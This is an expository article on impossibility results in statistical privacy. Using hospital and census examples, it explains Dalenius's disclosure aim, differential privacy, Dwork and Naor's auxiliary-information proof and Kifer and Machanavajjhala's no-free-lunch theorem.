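# Why no privacy or fairness guarantee can hold against every adversary, and which assumptions make one possible

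## What a privacy or fairness guarantee has to specify

A privacy guarantee is a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a particular person from released data. A fairness guarantee limits how unequally anyone can treat groups of people by using the data. Proofs show that no useful release can provide either guarantee against every reader on every kind of data. Existing guarantees are possible because they restrict something, such as what the data look like, what readers already know or what counts as harm.

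Watson (2026) opens *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* with a hospital that wants to publish health statistics for researchers but must keep each patient's record private. Watson points out that the difficulty is partly conceptual, because someone has to define what it means for the release to be private. Deleting the patients' names is not enough, because readers can use outside facts to identify them.

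The data here are the patients' records. The mechanism is the procedure that turns them into what the hospital releases, such as a table it publishes once or a service that answers researchers' questions one at a time. Utility is how much an honest researcher can learn from the result.

A guarantee also has to specify what counts as harm. A reader who works out a patient's diagnosis with complete certainty has plainly caused harm, but certainty comes in degrees. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025), which deals with census and survey agencies, asks whether 99.99999% certainty amounts to a disclosure and, if so, whether 99%, 95% or 50% does too. The framework lets each agency set its own level.

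The adversary is anyone who uses the release to do the harm, intentionally or not. This includes an insurer that raises a patient's premium and a researcher who accidentally learns a neighbour's diagnosis. Auxiliary information is whatever the adversary knows from other sources, such as newspapers, earlier medical studies, or seeing the neighbour in the waiting room. Dwork and Naor (2010) argue in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a rigorous treatment of privacy has to define all of these.

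Encryption protects a conversation because the recipient holds a key and the eavesdropper does not. It can't protect a published table this way, because the table has no key. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that the adversary is also a legitimate user of the statistics, so the adversary can learn whatever researchers learn from the table.

### Dalenius's aim

The most ambitious privacy guarantee is named after the statistician Tore Dalenius. In its usual wording, access to a statistical database should let nobody learn anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. This is Dwork and Naor's paraphrase, although some later papers, including Watson's, print it as a quotation from Dalenius's 1977 article. In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and Hawes (2022) quote the original, which defines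 a disclosure as a release that lets someone determine a value "more accurately than is possible without access to" the statistics.

Dalenius did not believe that an agency could prevent every disclosure of this kind. He wrote that one might argue that "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics". Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, read this as an early recognition that complete protection is impossible. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, note that he also called eliminating disclosure "not operationally feasible". Dwork and Naor later proved that a useful database cannot prevent every such disclosure when the adversary has the right auxiliary information.

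A rule that prevented all disclosure, as Dalenius defines it, would forbid publishing that smoking causes cancer. Abowd and Hawes use the example of Hammond and Horn's 1954 study, which linked cigarettes to death from lung cancer in a cohort of 187,866 American men. Anyone who has read the study can better estimate the lung cancer risk of a man born in 1985 who smokes, and an insurer can charge him for it. By Dalenius's definition, the study disclosed something about him, even though the researchers collected their records before he was born and so had none of his.

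### The order of the claims

A universal guarantee would cover every adversary and every kind of data. The hospital would have to fix its mechanism before knowing the adversary, the auxiliary information or the data, and that one mechanism would have to withstand all of them without changes. Finding a separate mechanism for each adversary is much easier.

Suppose the hospital rounds every count to the nearest ten, with fives going up. A nurse knows that 14 patients on a ward have hepatitis and is unsure only about one other. The hospital will publish 20 if that patient has it and 10 if not, so she learns the answer. The hospital can stop her by always rounding down, since 14 and 15 then both become 10. But a nurse who knows of 19 cases and is unsure about one other would then learn the answer, because 19 becomes 10 and 20 stays 20. Rounding to the nearest ten would have stopped this second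 nurse, since 19 and 20 both become 20, so neither rule stops both nurses.

The same goes for the data-generating distribution, which gives the probability of each possible dataset, including how people's records depend on one another. A mechanism that is safe when patients fall ill independently may be unsafe when whole families fall ill together, and a universal guarantee has to hold in both cases.

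One adversary and one distribution per mechanism would be enough to refute such a guarantee. Dwork and Naor prove a stronger result: for any mechanism and any rule for deciding what counts as a breach, they construct an adversary and a source of auxiliary information that succeed on every distribution meeting certain technical conditions. They concede that this adversary is "arguably contrived". A contrived adversary still refutes a guarantee against every adversary, but the concession matters a good deal to a hospital deciding what to publish.

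The hospital can meet the universal standard by publishing nothing, or only random digits, because nobody then learns anything about anyone. An impossibility proof therefore has to define a useful release, because otherwise these releases are counterexamples. Dwork and Naor define usefulness with a list of yes-or-no questions about the data, whose answers the analyst cannot guess in advance but can mostly read off the release. They also put two conditions on a breach. It must be hard to produce without access to the data, since otherwise the patients had no privacy to lose. Someone who holds the full data must also be able to produce one, since otherwise the hospital could hand over every record without causing a breach.

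A fairness guarantee has the same form, but the harm is worse treatment of a group, and the adversary is either a decision-maker who uses the release to discriminate or an auditor who picks the groups to check. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) shows that the core definitions of privacy and fairness match mathematically, so some theorems about privacy are also theorems about fairness.

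### Differential privacy

Dalenius's definition compares what an adversary can work out with the release and without it. Differential privacy instead compares the actual release with what it would have been if one person's record were missing. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) introduced the name for this measure of the extra risk a person runs by taking part.

Let M be a mechanism that uses some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs,

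Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

D and D′ are interchangeable, so adding a record can multiply or divide the probability of an output by at most e^ε. The probabilities come only from M's own randomness, and the formula includes no data-generating distribution or adversary. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, which makes the release useless. Dwork mentions 0.01, 0.1, ln 2 (about 0.69) and ln 3 (about 1.1) as possible values of ε, and regards the choice as a social question.

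Suppose 100 of the hospital's patients have diabetes, and the hospital wants to publish the count with ε = 0.1. It adds a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's density at z is (1/(2b)) × e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so b has to be 1/ε, which is 10 here. The variance is 2b², or 200, so the standard deviation is about 14. About 95% of the time, the published number falls within 30 of the true count.

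Suppose the hospital publishes 107 and the true count is 100. The noise was then 7, which has density 0.05 × e^(−0.7), or about 0.0248. If one of those patients had stayed out of the data, the true count would be 99. The noise would then have to be 8, which has density 0.05 × e^(−0.8), or about 0.0225. The ratio of the two densities is e^0.1, or about 1.105. No other published number gives a larger ratio, because shifting the noise by one changes the exponent by at most 0.1.

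The noise is the same size regardless of how many patients the hospital has. An error of 14 barely affects a count of 30,000 but is almost half of a count of 30, so counts of rare diseases and small groups lose the most accuracy.

Suppose an adversary knows every other record and thinks Alice's record is equally likely to be in the data or not. Under this guarantee, whatever number the hospital publishes can raise the adversary's odds that her record is included from even to at most 1.105 to 1. In percentages, the adversary's 50% can rise to at most 52.5% or fall to no lower than 47.5%.

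The guarantee applies to each person who might contribute a record, and it limits only the difference that the record makes. If an insurer who reads the statistics would turn Alice down with probability 20% when her record is missing, then including it raises the probability to 22.1% at most. The guarantee does not help the smoker born in 1985. His premium goes up because of what the study found about smokers, and a useful differentially private version of the study would have found the same thing. Dwork and Naor say that a bad disclosure can still occur, but that the person could not have prevented it by staying out of the data.

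Researchers have disagreed for years over whether the definition of differential privacy hides assumptions. Some argue that it requires the records to be independent of one another, others that it requires the adversary to know all the records but one. Tschantz and colleagues reply that it requires neither. They read differential privacy as a bound on a causal effect, in which changing one record and nothing else has little effect on the output's probabilities. The assumptions become necessary for a stronger guarantee that limits what the release reveals about Alice.

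Bailie and colleagues quantify the gap. For an adversary who knows all the other records, the release can change the probability of any value in Alice's record by a factor of at most e^ε. For adversaries in general, the limit is e^(nε), where n is the number of records, and the factor approaches this limit as the records become totally dependent on one another. When n is in the thousands, the limit is too large to guarantee much privacy.

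### Adding up ε

Two counts that look harmless can together reveal private information about one person. In Dwork's example, an analyst asks a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second count from the first shows whether X has the trait. Both questions cover nearly everyone in the database, so a ban on questions about small groups would not have blocked either one.

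If the hospital answers two questions, each with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, the answers together satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.2. The probability of a pair of answers is the product of the separate probabilities, so the two factors of e^0.1 multiply to e^0.2. In general, two releases with ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ + ε₂, even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

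An analyst who asks the same question repeatedly can average away the noise. After a hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each, the average typically lies within about 1.4 of the true count. The ε values then sum to 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

A hospital that wants to keep the total ε at 0.1 can instead decide in advance how many questions it will answer, and add more noise to each answer. With two counts, the noise scale doubles to 20 and the variance of each answer rises from 200 to 800. Some tables don't need this extra noise. For example, if every patient belongs to exactly one age group, adding or removing a patient changes one cell of the table by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so noise of scale 10 in each cell is enough to keep the entire table at ε = 0.1.

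Privacy loss adds up across the people in a group, as it does across questions. If all four members of a family join the dataset, together they can change the probability of an output by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5.

Abowd and Hawes, who work at the US Census Bureau, compare this accounting to the invention of double-entry bookkeeping. In cell suppression, an older method, an agency blanks out sensitive cells and enough others to stop readers from recovering the sensitive values by subtraction. This method relies on similar accounting in principle, but its guarantees do not combine. If the agency processes two sets of tables separately and publishes both, it can no longer prove that the sensitive cells in either set are safe. For the 2020 census, the Bureau has to continue its accounting for 72 years, until the National Archives releases the records themselves on April 1, 2092.

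## Average heights and one person's height: how outside information defeats a useful database

Dwork and Naor use a parable to explain their proof against Dalenius's aim. Suppose people consider their exact height private, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. An adversary already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio interviewer, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database gives that average as 66 inches, the adversary learns that Gross is 64 inches tall. Someone who knows the same fact about Gross but can't see the database learns much less.

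The average is a fact about a large group, and the database works as its designers intended. Making the average less precise doesn't help much. If the database rounds it to the nearest inch, the adversary still knows Gross's height to within half an inch.

The parable works only if the adversary can't find the average elsewhere, since otherwise the database adds nothing to what the adversary can learn. Dwork makes this assumption explicit in a later version about Alan Turing, in which nobody can feasibly run a new study to measure the averages.

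Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Inferential or Differential*, object that the hint about Gross is already sensitive. They compare it to the statement that someone has HIV check-ups ten times as often as average, which reveals something private whatever the average is. This is a fair criticism of the parable, because a reader with a rough idea of women's heights can already estimate Gross's from the hint. The objection has much less force against the proof, where the hint is a string of bits that looks almost random to anyone without the database.

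### The attack in four bits

The proof compares two readers who receive the same hint. The adversary also sees the release but the simulator does not, so the simulator's success rate measures how much can be learned from the hint alone. If the adversary nearly always succeeds and the simulator nearly always fails, the adversary's success depends on the release, which violates Dalenius's aim.

An auxiliary information generator, a procedure with access to all the raw data, produces the hint by combining a privacy breach with the utility vector. A privacy breach is any string of bits that a fixed test accepts as a disclosure about the data. Dwork and Naor leave the test open, so a breach could be a diagnosis, an address or a whole record. The utility vector is the list of yes-or-no answers that define a useful release, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

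Suppose Alice took four medical tests at the hospital and the results were positive, negative, positive and positive, so her secret is 1011. The hospital's published statistics show whether admissions rose on each of its four wards. They rose only on the second and third, so the string from the statistics is 0110. The generator combines the two strings with XOR, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ.

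| String | Bits |
|---|---|
| Alice's secret | 1011 |
| Published statistics | 0110 |
| Hint (the XOR of the two) | 1101 |

The adversary reads 0110 from the release, XORs it with the hint, and gets Alice's secret, 1011. The height parable works the same way, with subtraction instead of XOR. The hint is that the private height is two inches below the published average, so the adversary subtracts two inches from the average to get the height.

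The simulator has only the hint, 1101. Alice's results could be 0000, if the statistics are 1101, or 1111, if the statistics are 0010. Each of the 16 possible sets of results fits exactly one set of statistics. If all 16 sets of statistics are equally likely whatever Alice's results are, the hint does not change the odds of any result. Cryptographers call a random string used this way a one-time pad, and no amount of computing power can break it.

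The statistics must be unpredictable even to someone who knows Alice's results. Suppose the statistics were 0110 whenever her results were 1011, and 0000 otherwise. The hint 1101 could then come only from 1011 or 1101, so the simulator could narrow her results from 16 possibilities to two.

### Making a pad from real statistics

Real statistics are rarely as unpredictable as coin flips. In a bad winter, each ward might have a 90% chance of a rise in admissions. The simulator can then guess that the statistics are 1111 and flip every bit of the hint. If the wards are independent, all four of Alice's results will be correct about 66% of the time.

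Dwork and Naor measure unpredictability with min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome. If that outcome has probability p, the min-entropy is −log₂ p bits. Four fair coin flips have a min-entropy of 4 bits, because every outcome has probability 1/16. The four wards in the bad winter have only about 0.6 bits. Their Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, is about 1.9 bits. Min-entropy is the right measure here because the simulator needs only one good guess.

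The generator solves this problem by starting with many more answers than it needs and using a randomness extractor to condense them into a short pad. One simple extractor picks a random group of answers for each bit of the pad and makes the bit 1 if the group contains an odd number of yeses. Even if every answer has a 90% chance of being yes, a group of 20 independent answers contains an even number of yeses about 50.6% of the time, which is close to a fair coin.

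No fixed choice of groups works for every data-generating distribution, because some distributions would make the number of yeses in those groups almost always even. The generator therefore chooses the groups at random and includes the choice, known as the seed, in the hint. The adversary needs the seed to rebuild the pad. The simulator also receives the seed, but it can't rebuild the pad without the answers.

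The answers need a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + Υ bits, where ℓ is the length of the secret and Υ is a reserve for the extractor to use up. With the standard constructions, Υ must be at least 2 log₂(1/ε). Here ε is the pad's distance from perfect coin flips, so replacing the pad with a perfect one would change the probability of any event involving the pad and the seed by at most ε. For a 20-bit secret and an ε of 2^−20 (about one in a million), Υ must be at least 40, so the answers need at least 100 bits of min-entropy.

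Most of the 100 bits are there to keep the pad unpredictable to someone who knows the secret. Dwork and Naor prove that, given the secret, the answers have at least 60 bits of min-entropy, except with probability at most 2^−20. Suppose this were false. Someone could then guess the secret at random, which works with probability 2^−20, and guess the answers most likely to go with it. They would get all the answers right with probability greater than 2^−20 × 2^−20 × 2^−60 = 2^−100, which contradicts the original 100 bits of min-entropy. The extractor uses up 40 of the remaining 60 bits and produces a 20-bit pad.

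### Why noise does not stop the attack

The hospital might add noise as a defense, making some of the answers wrong. A single wrong answer can change whether a group has an odd number of yeses, and the adversary would then compute the wrong pad. The generator can't correct for this in advance because it has no information about which answers the noise will change.

Dwork and Naor solve this problem with a fuzzy extractor, which produces the same pad from two slightly different sets of answers. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making cryptographic keys from noisy measurements such as fingerprints, includes a construction that uses an error-correcting code.

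The simplest such code repeats each bit three times. Suppose the generator has the answers 010. It flips a coin, gets 1, writes this as 111 and XORs it with the answers. It puts the result, 101, in the hint. Because of the noise, the adversary sees the answers as 011. It XORs these with 101 and gets 110. The generator must have started from either 000 or 111, and 110 is closer to 111, so the coin showed 1. The adversary and the generator now share a random bit, even though they disagree about one of the three answers.

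But the hint now reveals some information about the answers. Anyone who sees the hint 101 knows that the generator's answers were either 010 or 101, so the three answers yield only one bit of pad. An attack on a noisy release therefore needs answers with more min-entropy to begin with.

This extra information might also reveal private information on its own. To prevent that, the generator runs the hospital's own mechanism and takes its answers from the output instead of the raw data. The hospital considers any such output safe to publish, so anything the generator computes from it is equally safe. If the mechanism never gets more than 10 of 300 answers wrong, the generator's and adversary's versions differ in at most 20 places, so a code that corrects 20 errors is enough.

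Differentially private releases that are accurate enough to be useful are therefore open to the attack too. The hospital could prevent the attack by adding so much noise that no suitable code could correct the errors, but honest researchers would then lose the answers as well.

### How large the gap is

Dwork and Naor prove that the adversary's probability of success exceeds the simulator's by at least

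1 − (γ + μ + ε + 2^−ℓ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Probability that the data contain no breach of length ℓ | 0.01 |
| μ | Best possible chance of producing a breach from the release without the hint | 0.05 |
| ε | Distance of the pad from perfect coin flips | 0.000001 |
| 2^−ℓ | Limit on the probability that the secret makes the answers too easy to guess, here with ℓ = 20 | 0.000001 |

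With these values, the adversary succeeds at least 99% of the time and the simulator at most about 5% of the time, so the gap is about 0.94. The ε in this formula is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. A smaller ε here means a better pad, which helps the attack.

The guarantee is weaker for short secrets. A random guess at Alice's four results is right one time in sixteen, so μ can't be much below 0.06, and 2^−ℓ is also about 0.06. With γ still at 0.01, the guaranteed gap is about 0.87. Dwork's 2006 version of the theorem has no 2^−ℓ term, because Dwork assumes that the answers stay unpredictable whatever the secret is.

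A small μ means that the hospital's mechanism works well against readers with no outside information. The theorem is about such mechanisms, which fail only when someone supplies the hint. The adversary then only has to read the answers, rebuild the pad and apply XOR, which requires no knowledge of medicine, the patients or the data-generating distribution.

### What a contrived adversary proves

The generator is the theorem's main weakness as a guide to practice. It has access to the entire database, including Alice's test results, and encodes those results in an elaborate way. An insider with the same access could simply tell the adversary the results. The proof excludes this case because the simulator would then succeed too, so the release would not be the cause of the disclosure.

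The theorem rules out only the promise that a useful release is safe whatever its readers already know. It does not estimate how often real releases harm people or what real adversaries are likely to know. Dwork and Naor concede that the adversary is arguably contrived, and they warn against concluding that researchers should give up on limiting disclosure. Wu (2013) argues more generally in *Defining Privacy and Utility in Data Sets* that people easily overgeneralise the field's technical results when they pay too little attention to the definitions of privacy and utility behind them.

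A much simpler argument shows that outside information can turn any informative release into a disclosure. Suppose an adversary knows that Alice has diabetes if the hospital publishes an even number, and doesn't have it if the number is odd. The adversary then learns whether she has diabetes from any number the hospital publishes. Datta and colleagues prove a general version of this, and call Dwork and Naor's result stronger. Dwork and Naor also show that the adversary almost always succeeds with a hint that is nearly useless on its own. Their attack works even if everyone knows the distribution that generates the data, whereas another impossibility theorem needs no outside information but lets the distribution vary.

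Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They point out that the proof works only if the useful answers are harder to guess than the secret, because otherwise the answers couldn't hide it. But many results that researchers want are easy to guess for someone who knows the population well. For example, the average height in a large random sample is very close to the population average. They would let a database publish predictable facts like this one and protect only facts that remain hard to guess even for someone who knows the data-generating distribution.

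Saeidian and colleagues prove that if a mechanism's leakage stays below a certain limit under the true distribution, no adversary can become certain of any fact whose min-entropy is above that limit. This holds whatever the adversary's prior beliefs, as long as they don't exclude a dataset that could really occur. The guarantee needs assumptions about the true distribution, and it narrows what counts as harm. An adversary who doesn't know the average height of Lithuanian women can still learn Gross's height from the database. Saeidian and colleagues don't count this as a breach, because an adversary who knew the distribution of heights could have worked out her height anyway.

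Assuming that adversaries have limited computing power doesn't help here, though cryptographers often use that assumption to achieve otherwise impossible goals. If a breach is easy to find in the raw data, the generator only has to run the hospital's mechanism and do what an ordinary researcher would do with the output. The adversary also needs little computing power, and the simulator would fail even with an unlimited amount.

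Yet encryption achieves something very close to Dalenius's aim. Five years after Dalenius's article, Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security, which means that an eavesdropper can learn nothing about a message from its encrypted form that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork explains that this is possible because the generator can't predict what the eavesdropper will see. Even if the generator knows whether a message is 0 or 1, that gives it no information about the encrypted text, so it has nothing to make a pad from. A database has no key to separate adversaries from intended readers, so a generator that knows the data can predict most of what the adversary will learn.

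### From absolute to relative guarantees

The adversary can learn Gross's height even if she is not in the database. She therefore can't protect herself by refusing to take part, and the hospital or agency that runs the database can't protect her by deleting her record. Dwork and Frank McSherry, a computer scientist who helped develop differential privacy, responded by moving away from absolute guarantees like Dalenius's, which limit what an adversary can learn from a release. They turned to the relative guarantee of differential privacy, which limits only how much one person's record can affect the release.

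Absolute guarantees can fail even without elaborate hints. Dwork imagines an adversary who believes that everyone has two left feet. If this adversary learns otherwise from a database, their beliefs about every person change, although nobody would say the database has invaded anyone's privacy.

Medical research provides a more serious case. A smoker's insurance premium can rise because of a study he took no part in. Dwork (2011) adds in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that such findings also help smokers. In the paper's parable, a smoker named Mary pays more for insurance but joins a programme to help her stop smoking.

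Suppose the insurer used to think that 5% of smokers developed lung disease, and the study found it in 1,500 of 10,000 smokers. The insurer's estimate for Mary triples to 15%. If Mary was one of the 1,500 and had stayed out of the study, the result would have been 1,499 out of 9,999, or 14.99%. A relative guarantee covers the difference between 14.99% and 15%, which a little noise can hide, but does not limit the rise from 5% to 15%.

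Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, turn this into a theorem about beliefs. They compare what an adversary would conclude from the actual release with what the same adversary would conclude from a release that leaves out Alice's data. If the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1, the probability the adversary assigns to any possible dataset differs between the two cases by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. This holds whatever the adversary knew or believed beforehand, including anything a hint could contain. No useful mechanism can similarly limit how much the adversary's beliefs change from before the release to after it.

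*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) points out that nobody can separate what the insurer learned about Mary herself from what it learned about smokers in general without further assumptions, such as that the adversary already knows every record except Mary's. Without such assumptions, a privacy guarantee can't limit only what the insurer learned about Mary.

The relative promise gives people a reason to cooperate. Dwork notes that participants face only slightly more risk than people who stay out, and that they gain very little by hiding or falsifying their data.

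Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) say in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* that a smoker in Mary's position, facing higher premiums, has clearly been harmed, but they adopt the view that the harm raises an ethical question about how insurers use statistics and is not a privacy violation. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) counts an unwanted inference as a privacy breach only if the person's own data caused it.

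This disagreement affected the 2020 US census. In a 2021 working paper, Kenny and colleagues used names and addresses to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were about as accurate with the Census Bureau's differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally. Ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. They regard the predictions as facts about populations, like a smoker's cancer risk, because each one combines the ethnic make-up of a census block with how common a surname is in each group, and so may change if the voter moves house. The predictions' accuracy violates Dalenius's standard but is compatible with the relative guarantee the Bureau had adopted.

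Wang and colleagues think that the relative guarantee leaves out too much. In a variation on their main example, a hospital database contains 1,000 women from Alice's postcode area, 990 of whom have HIV. The hospital publishes both counts, each with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. The ratio of the noisy counts typically falls within about two percentage points of the true 99%, so anyone who knows where Alice lives can infer that she almost certainly has HIV. Deleting her record would barely change the ratio, so differential privacy permits the release. Wang and colleagues consider such a release a breach, and argue that it is also one under Canada's Privacy Act. In their view, patients hand over their records because they trust the hospital to do everything it can to protect them, and the hospital fully controls what it publishes.

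## A count of patients that reveals one patient: why the data need assumptions

Dwork and Naor's adversary needs a hint computed from the data. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that knowing the data-generating distribution can be enough, if that distribution ties one person's record closely to everyone else's.

In their example, Bob has a sensitive attribute with several possible values. Suppose there are ten, numbered 1 to 10 and equally likely, and whenever Bob's value is j, exactly j × 10,000 of the hospital's patients have cancer. The hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, whose standard deviation is again about 14. If it publishes 30,007, Bob's value is almost certainly 3, because any other value would require noise of at least 9,993. An adversary who picks the nearest multiple of 10,000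 is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5,000 in magnitude, which has probability e^−500, or about one in 10^217.

The release satisfies differential privacy, because deleting Bob's record would lower the true count by at most one. But even without Bob's record, the adversary can infer whether he has cancer from the number of other patients who do.

### How little utility the theorem needs

Dwork and Naor call a release useful if it answers a list of questions whose answers the analyst can't predict. Kifer and Machanavajjhala require much less, only that the mechanism's output lets an analyst tell a few datasets apart. They measure this with a number called the discriminant.

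The discriminant ω(k, M) of a mechanism M is defined by choosing k datasets and assigning each one a set of possible outputs, so that no two sets overlap. For each such choice, let c be the lowest probability, across the k datasets, that M's output falls in the set assigned to the dataset it received. The discriminant is the largest c that any choice can achieve. If M ignores the data, its discriminant is at most 1/k.

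A mechanism with a low discriminant can't be useful, because nobody can learn much from a release that looks the same whatever the data are. But a mechanism can have a high discriminant and still not be useful. Machanavajjhala (2012), in a lecture also called *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, describes one that can distinguish tables with fewer than 100 records from tables with more than a billion. Its discriminant for k = 2 is 1, although few researchers would want to use it.

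Counts with Laplace noise easily pass this test. Suppose a hospital has n patients and k possible datasets, in which n/k, 2n/k, 3n/k and so on up to n patients have cancer. If each dataset is assigned the outputs within n/(3k) of its true count, the ranges don't overlap, and the output falls in the right one with probability 1 − e^(−εn/(3k)). For 1,200 patients, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 98%. For 12,000 patients and the same k and ε, the probability that the output falls outside the right range is about 4 in 10^18.

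Kifer and Machanavajjhala define a privacy failure using a guessing game. The adversary knows the distribution that a dataset is drawn from and has to answer a sensitive question about the dataset. The question has k equally likely answers, so without the mechanism's output the adversary's best guess is right with probability 1/k. The mechanism fails if its output lets the adversary guess correctly with probability close to 1.

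By the theorem, if a mechanism's discriminant for k is greater than 1 − δ, there is a distribution under which all k answers are equally likely and the adversary still wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof starts from the definition of the discriminant, which guarantees k datasets and k disjoint sets of outputs such that each dataset's output falls in its corresponding set with probability greater than 1 − δ. Let the distribution give each of these datasets probability 1/k and every other dataset probability zero, and let the sensitive question have a different answer in each of the k datasets. This is easy to arrange when the question is about Bob and the release is a count of cancer patients, because changing Bob's record moves the count by at most one. The adversary checks which of the k sets contains the output and gives the answer for the corresponding dataset.

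This distribution is as contrived as Dwork and Naor's hint. A real hospital has more than ten possible datasets, and nothing about Bob determines whether 30,000 or 40,000 other people have cancer. The theorem rules out only guarantees meant to hold for every distribution. Machanavajjhala notes that Dwork and Naor showed a useful private release needs assumptions about the adversary's background knowledge, and that this theorem shows it also needs assumptions about how the data arise.

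One assumption that works is that Bob's record is independent of everyone else's. The hospital's noisy count can then raise the adversary's probability for any one of Bob's ten possible values from 10% to at most 10.9%. The same mechanism with the same noise can therefore protect Bob almost completely or not at all, depending on how the data are distributed.

### The price of assuming nothing

A hospital could try to protect Bob under every distribution at once. Kifer and Machanavajjhala call this standard free-lunch privacy. It extends differential privacy's inequality to any two datasets, even ones with no records in common, so no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under another.

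This puts a ceiling on the discriminant. Suppose that each of k datasets produces an output in its own set with probability at least c. By the inequality, the first dataset must then also produce outputs in each of the other k − 1 sets with probability at least c × e^−ε. The sets don't overlap, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

c + (k − 1) × c × e^−ε ≤ 1, and so c ≤ e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε).

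| ε | Ceiling for k = 2 | Ceiling for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (output ignores the data) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

At ε = 1, a researcher trying to tell which of two very different datasets the hospital holds can't count on being right more than 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. With ten datasets, the limit is 23%. For the researcher to tell ten datasets apart with 95% reliability, the hospital would have to raise ε to about 5.1, which allows an output to be 171 times as likely under one dataset as under another.

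Free-lunch privacy requires the published count to look similar whether every patient in the dataset has cancer or none does. Machanavajjhala concludes that the noise has to grow in proportion to the number of records. For a hospital with 10,000 patients and ε = 0.1, the Laplace scale rises from 10 under differential privacy to 100,000 under free-lunch privacy, so the published count is almost useless for telling whether the hospital has any cancer patients. A larger hospital gets relatively more accurate counts under differential privacy, but not under free-lunch privacy.

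### One friendship that leads to others

Bob's connection to the cancer patients is artificial, so Kifer and Machanavajjhala also looked for data in which one person's actions really affect many other records. They chose social networks, where people meet new friends through their existing friends.

Suppose a network has a blue community and a green one. Its operator wants to publish the number of friendships between them without revealing whether Bob, who is blue, ever befriended Alice, who is green. A single friendship changes the count by 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε satisfies differential privacy for friendships. But if Bob did befriend Alice, he may have introduced her to his blue friends and met her green friends. Those people may have made further introductions, and the count includes all the resulting friendships between the two communities.

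Kifer and Machanavajjhala simulated the growth of such a network with and without Bob's first link between the communities. The network ended with about 119 cross-community links without it and about 240 with it. Noise scaled to hide a difference of 1 does not hide this difference of 121. At ε = 0.1, an adversary who guesses that Bob's link existed whenever the noisy count is above the midpoint of the two totals is right about 99.9% of the time. Making the two totals as hard to tell apart as neighbouring datasets would take a noise scale of 1,210, about five times the larger total.

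These calculations treat 119 and 240 as fixed. Real networks grow partly by chance, which would make the adversary less certain. But the operator can't rely on that without knowing how the network grows, because the gap between the two totals depends heavily on the growth model. Machanavajjhala notes that in some models the gap increases in proportion to the size of the network, and in others even faster. An operator who sets the noise using the wrong model may leave Bob's link exposed, and allowing for every model would again require free-lunch privacy.

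A stricter version of differential privacy, which protects all of a person's links instead of one link at a time, doesn't solve this problem either. Tschantz and colleagues discuss Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, in which Bob joins a network and introduces Alice to Charlie. The link between Alice and Charlie exists because of Bob, but it isn't one of his links under either version.

### Exact counts from an earlier release

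Records can also become tied together because someone has already published exact statistics about them. Machanavajjhala illustrates this with a table of four cells whose true counts are 2, 2, 2 and 8. Suppose the rows are two wards and the columns show whether patients have diabetes:

| | Diabetes | No diabetes | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ward B | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Exact total | 4 | 10 | 14 |

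The hospital published the totals years ago. It now wants to publish the four inner cells, with separate Laplace noise added to each. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose the rounded noisy counts are 1 and 3 for ward A and 1 and 10 for ward B. The adversary can use the exact totals to turn each noisy count into an estimate of the last cell, whose true value is 8.

| Noisy count | Calculation from the exact totals | Estimate |
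|---|---|---|
| Ward B, no diabetes: 10 | none needed | 10 |
| Ward B, diabetes: 1 | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Ward A, no diabetes: 3 | 10 − 3 | 7 |
| Ward A, diabetes: 1 | 10 − (4 − 1) | 7 |

The average is 8.25, which rounds to the true count. Each estimate has variance 2/ε², and the average of four independent estimates has a quarter of that variance.

If the exact totals leave only one number unknown in a table with k cells, the variance of the average falls to 2/(kε²). Suppose patients answered 16 yes-or-no questions, so the table has 2^16 = 65,536 cells, and the hospital had already published exact counts for every combination of answers to any 15 of them. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.055. Rounding to the nearest whole number fails only if the error reaches 0.5, about nine standard deviations, so the adversary almost certainly recovers every cell exactly.

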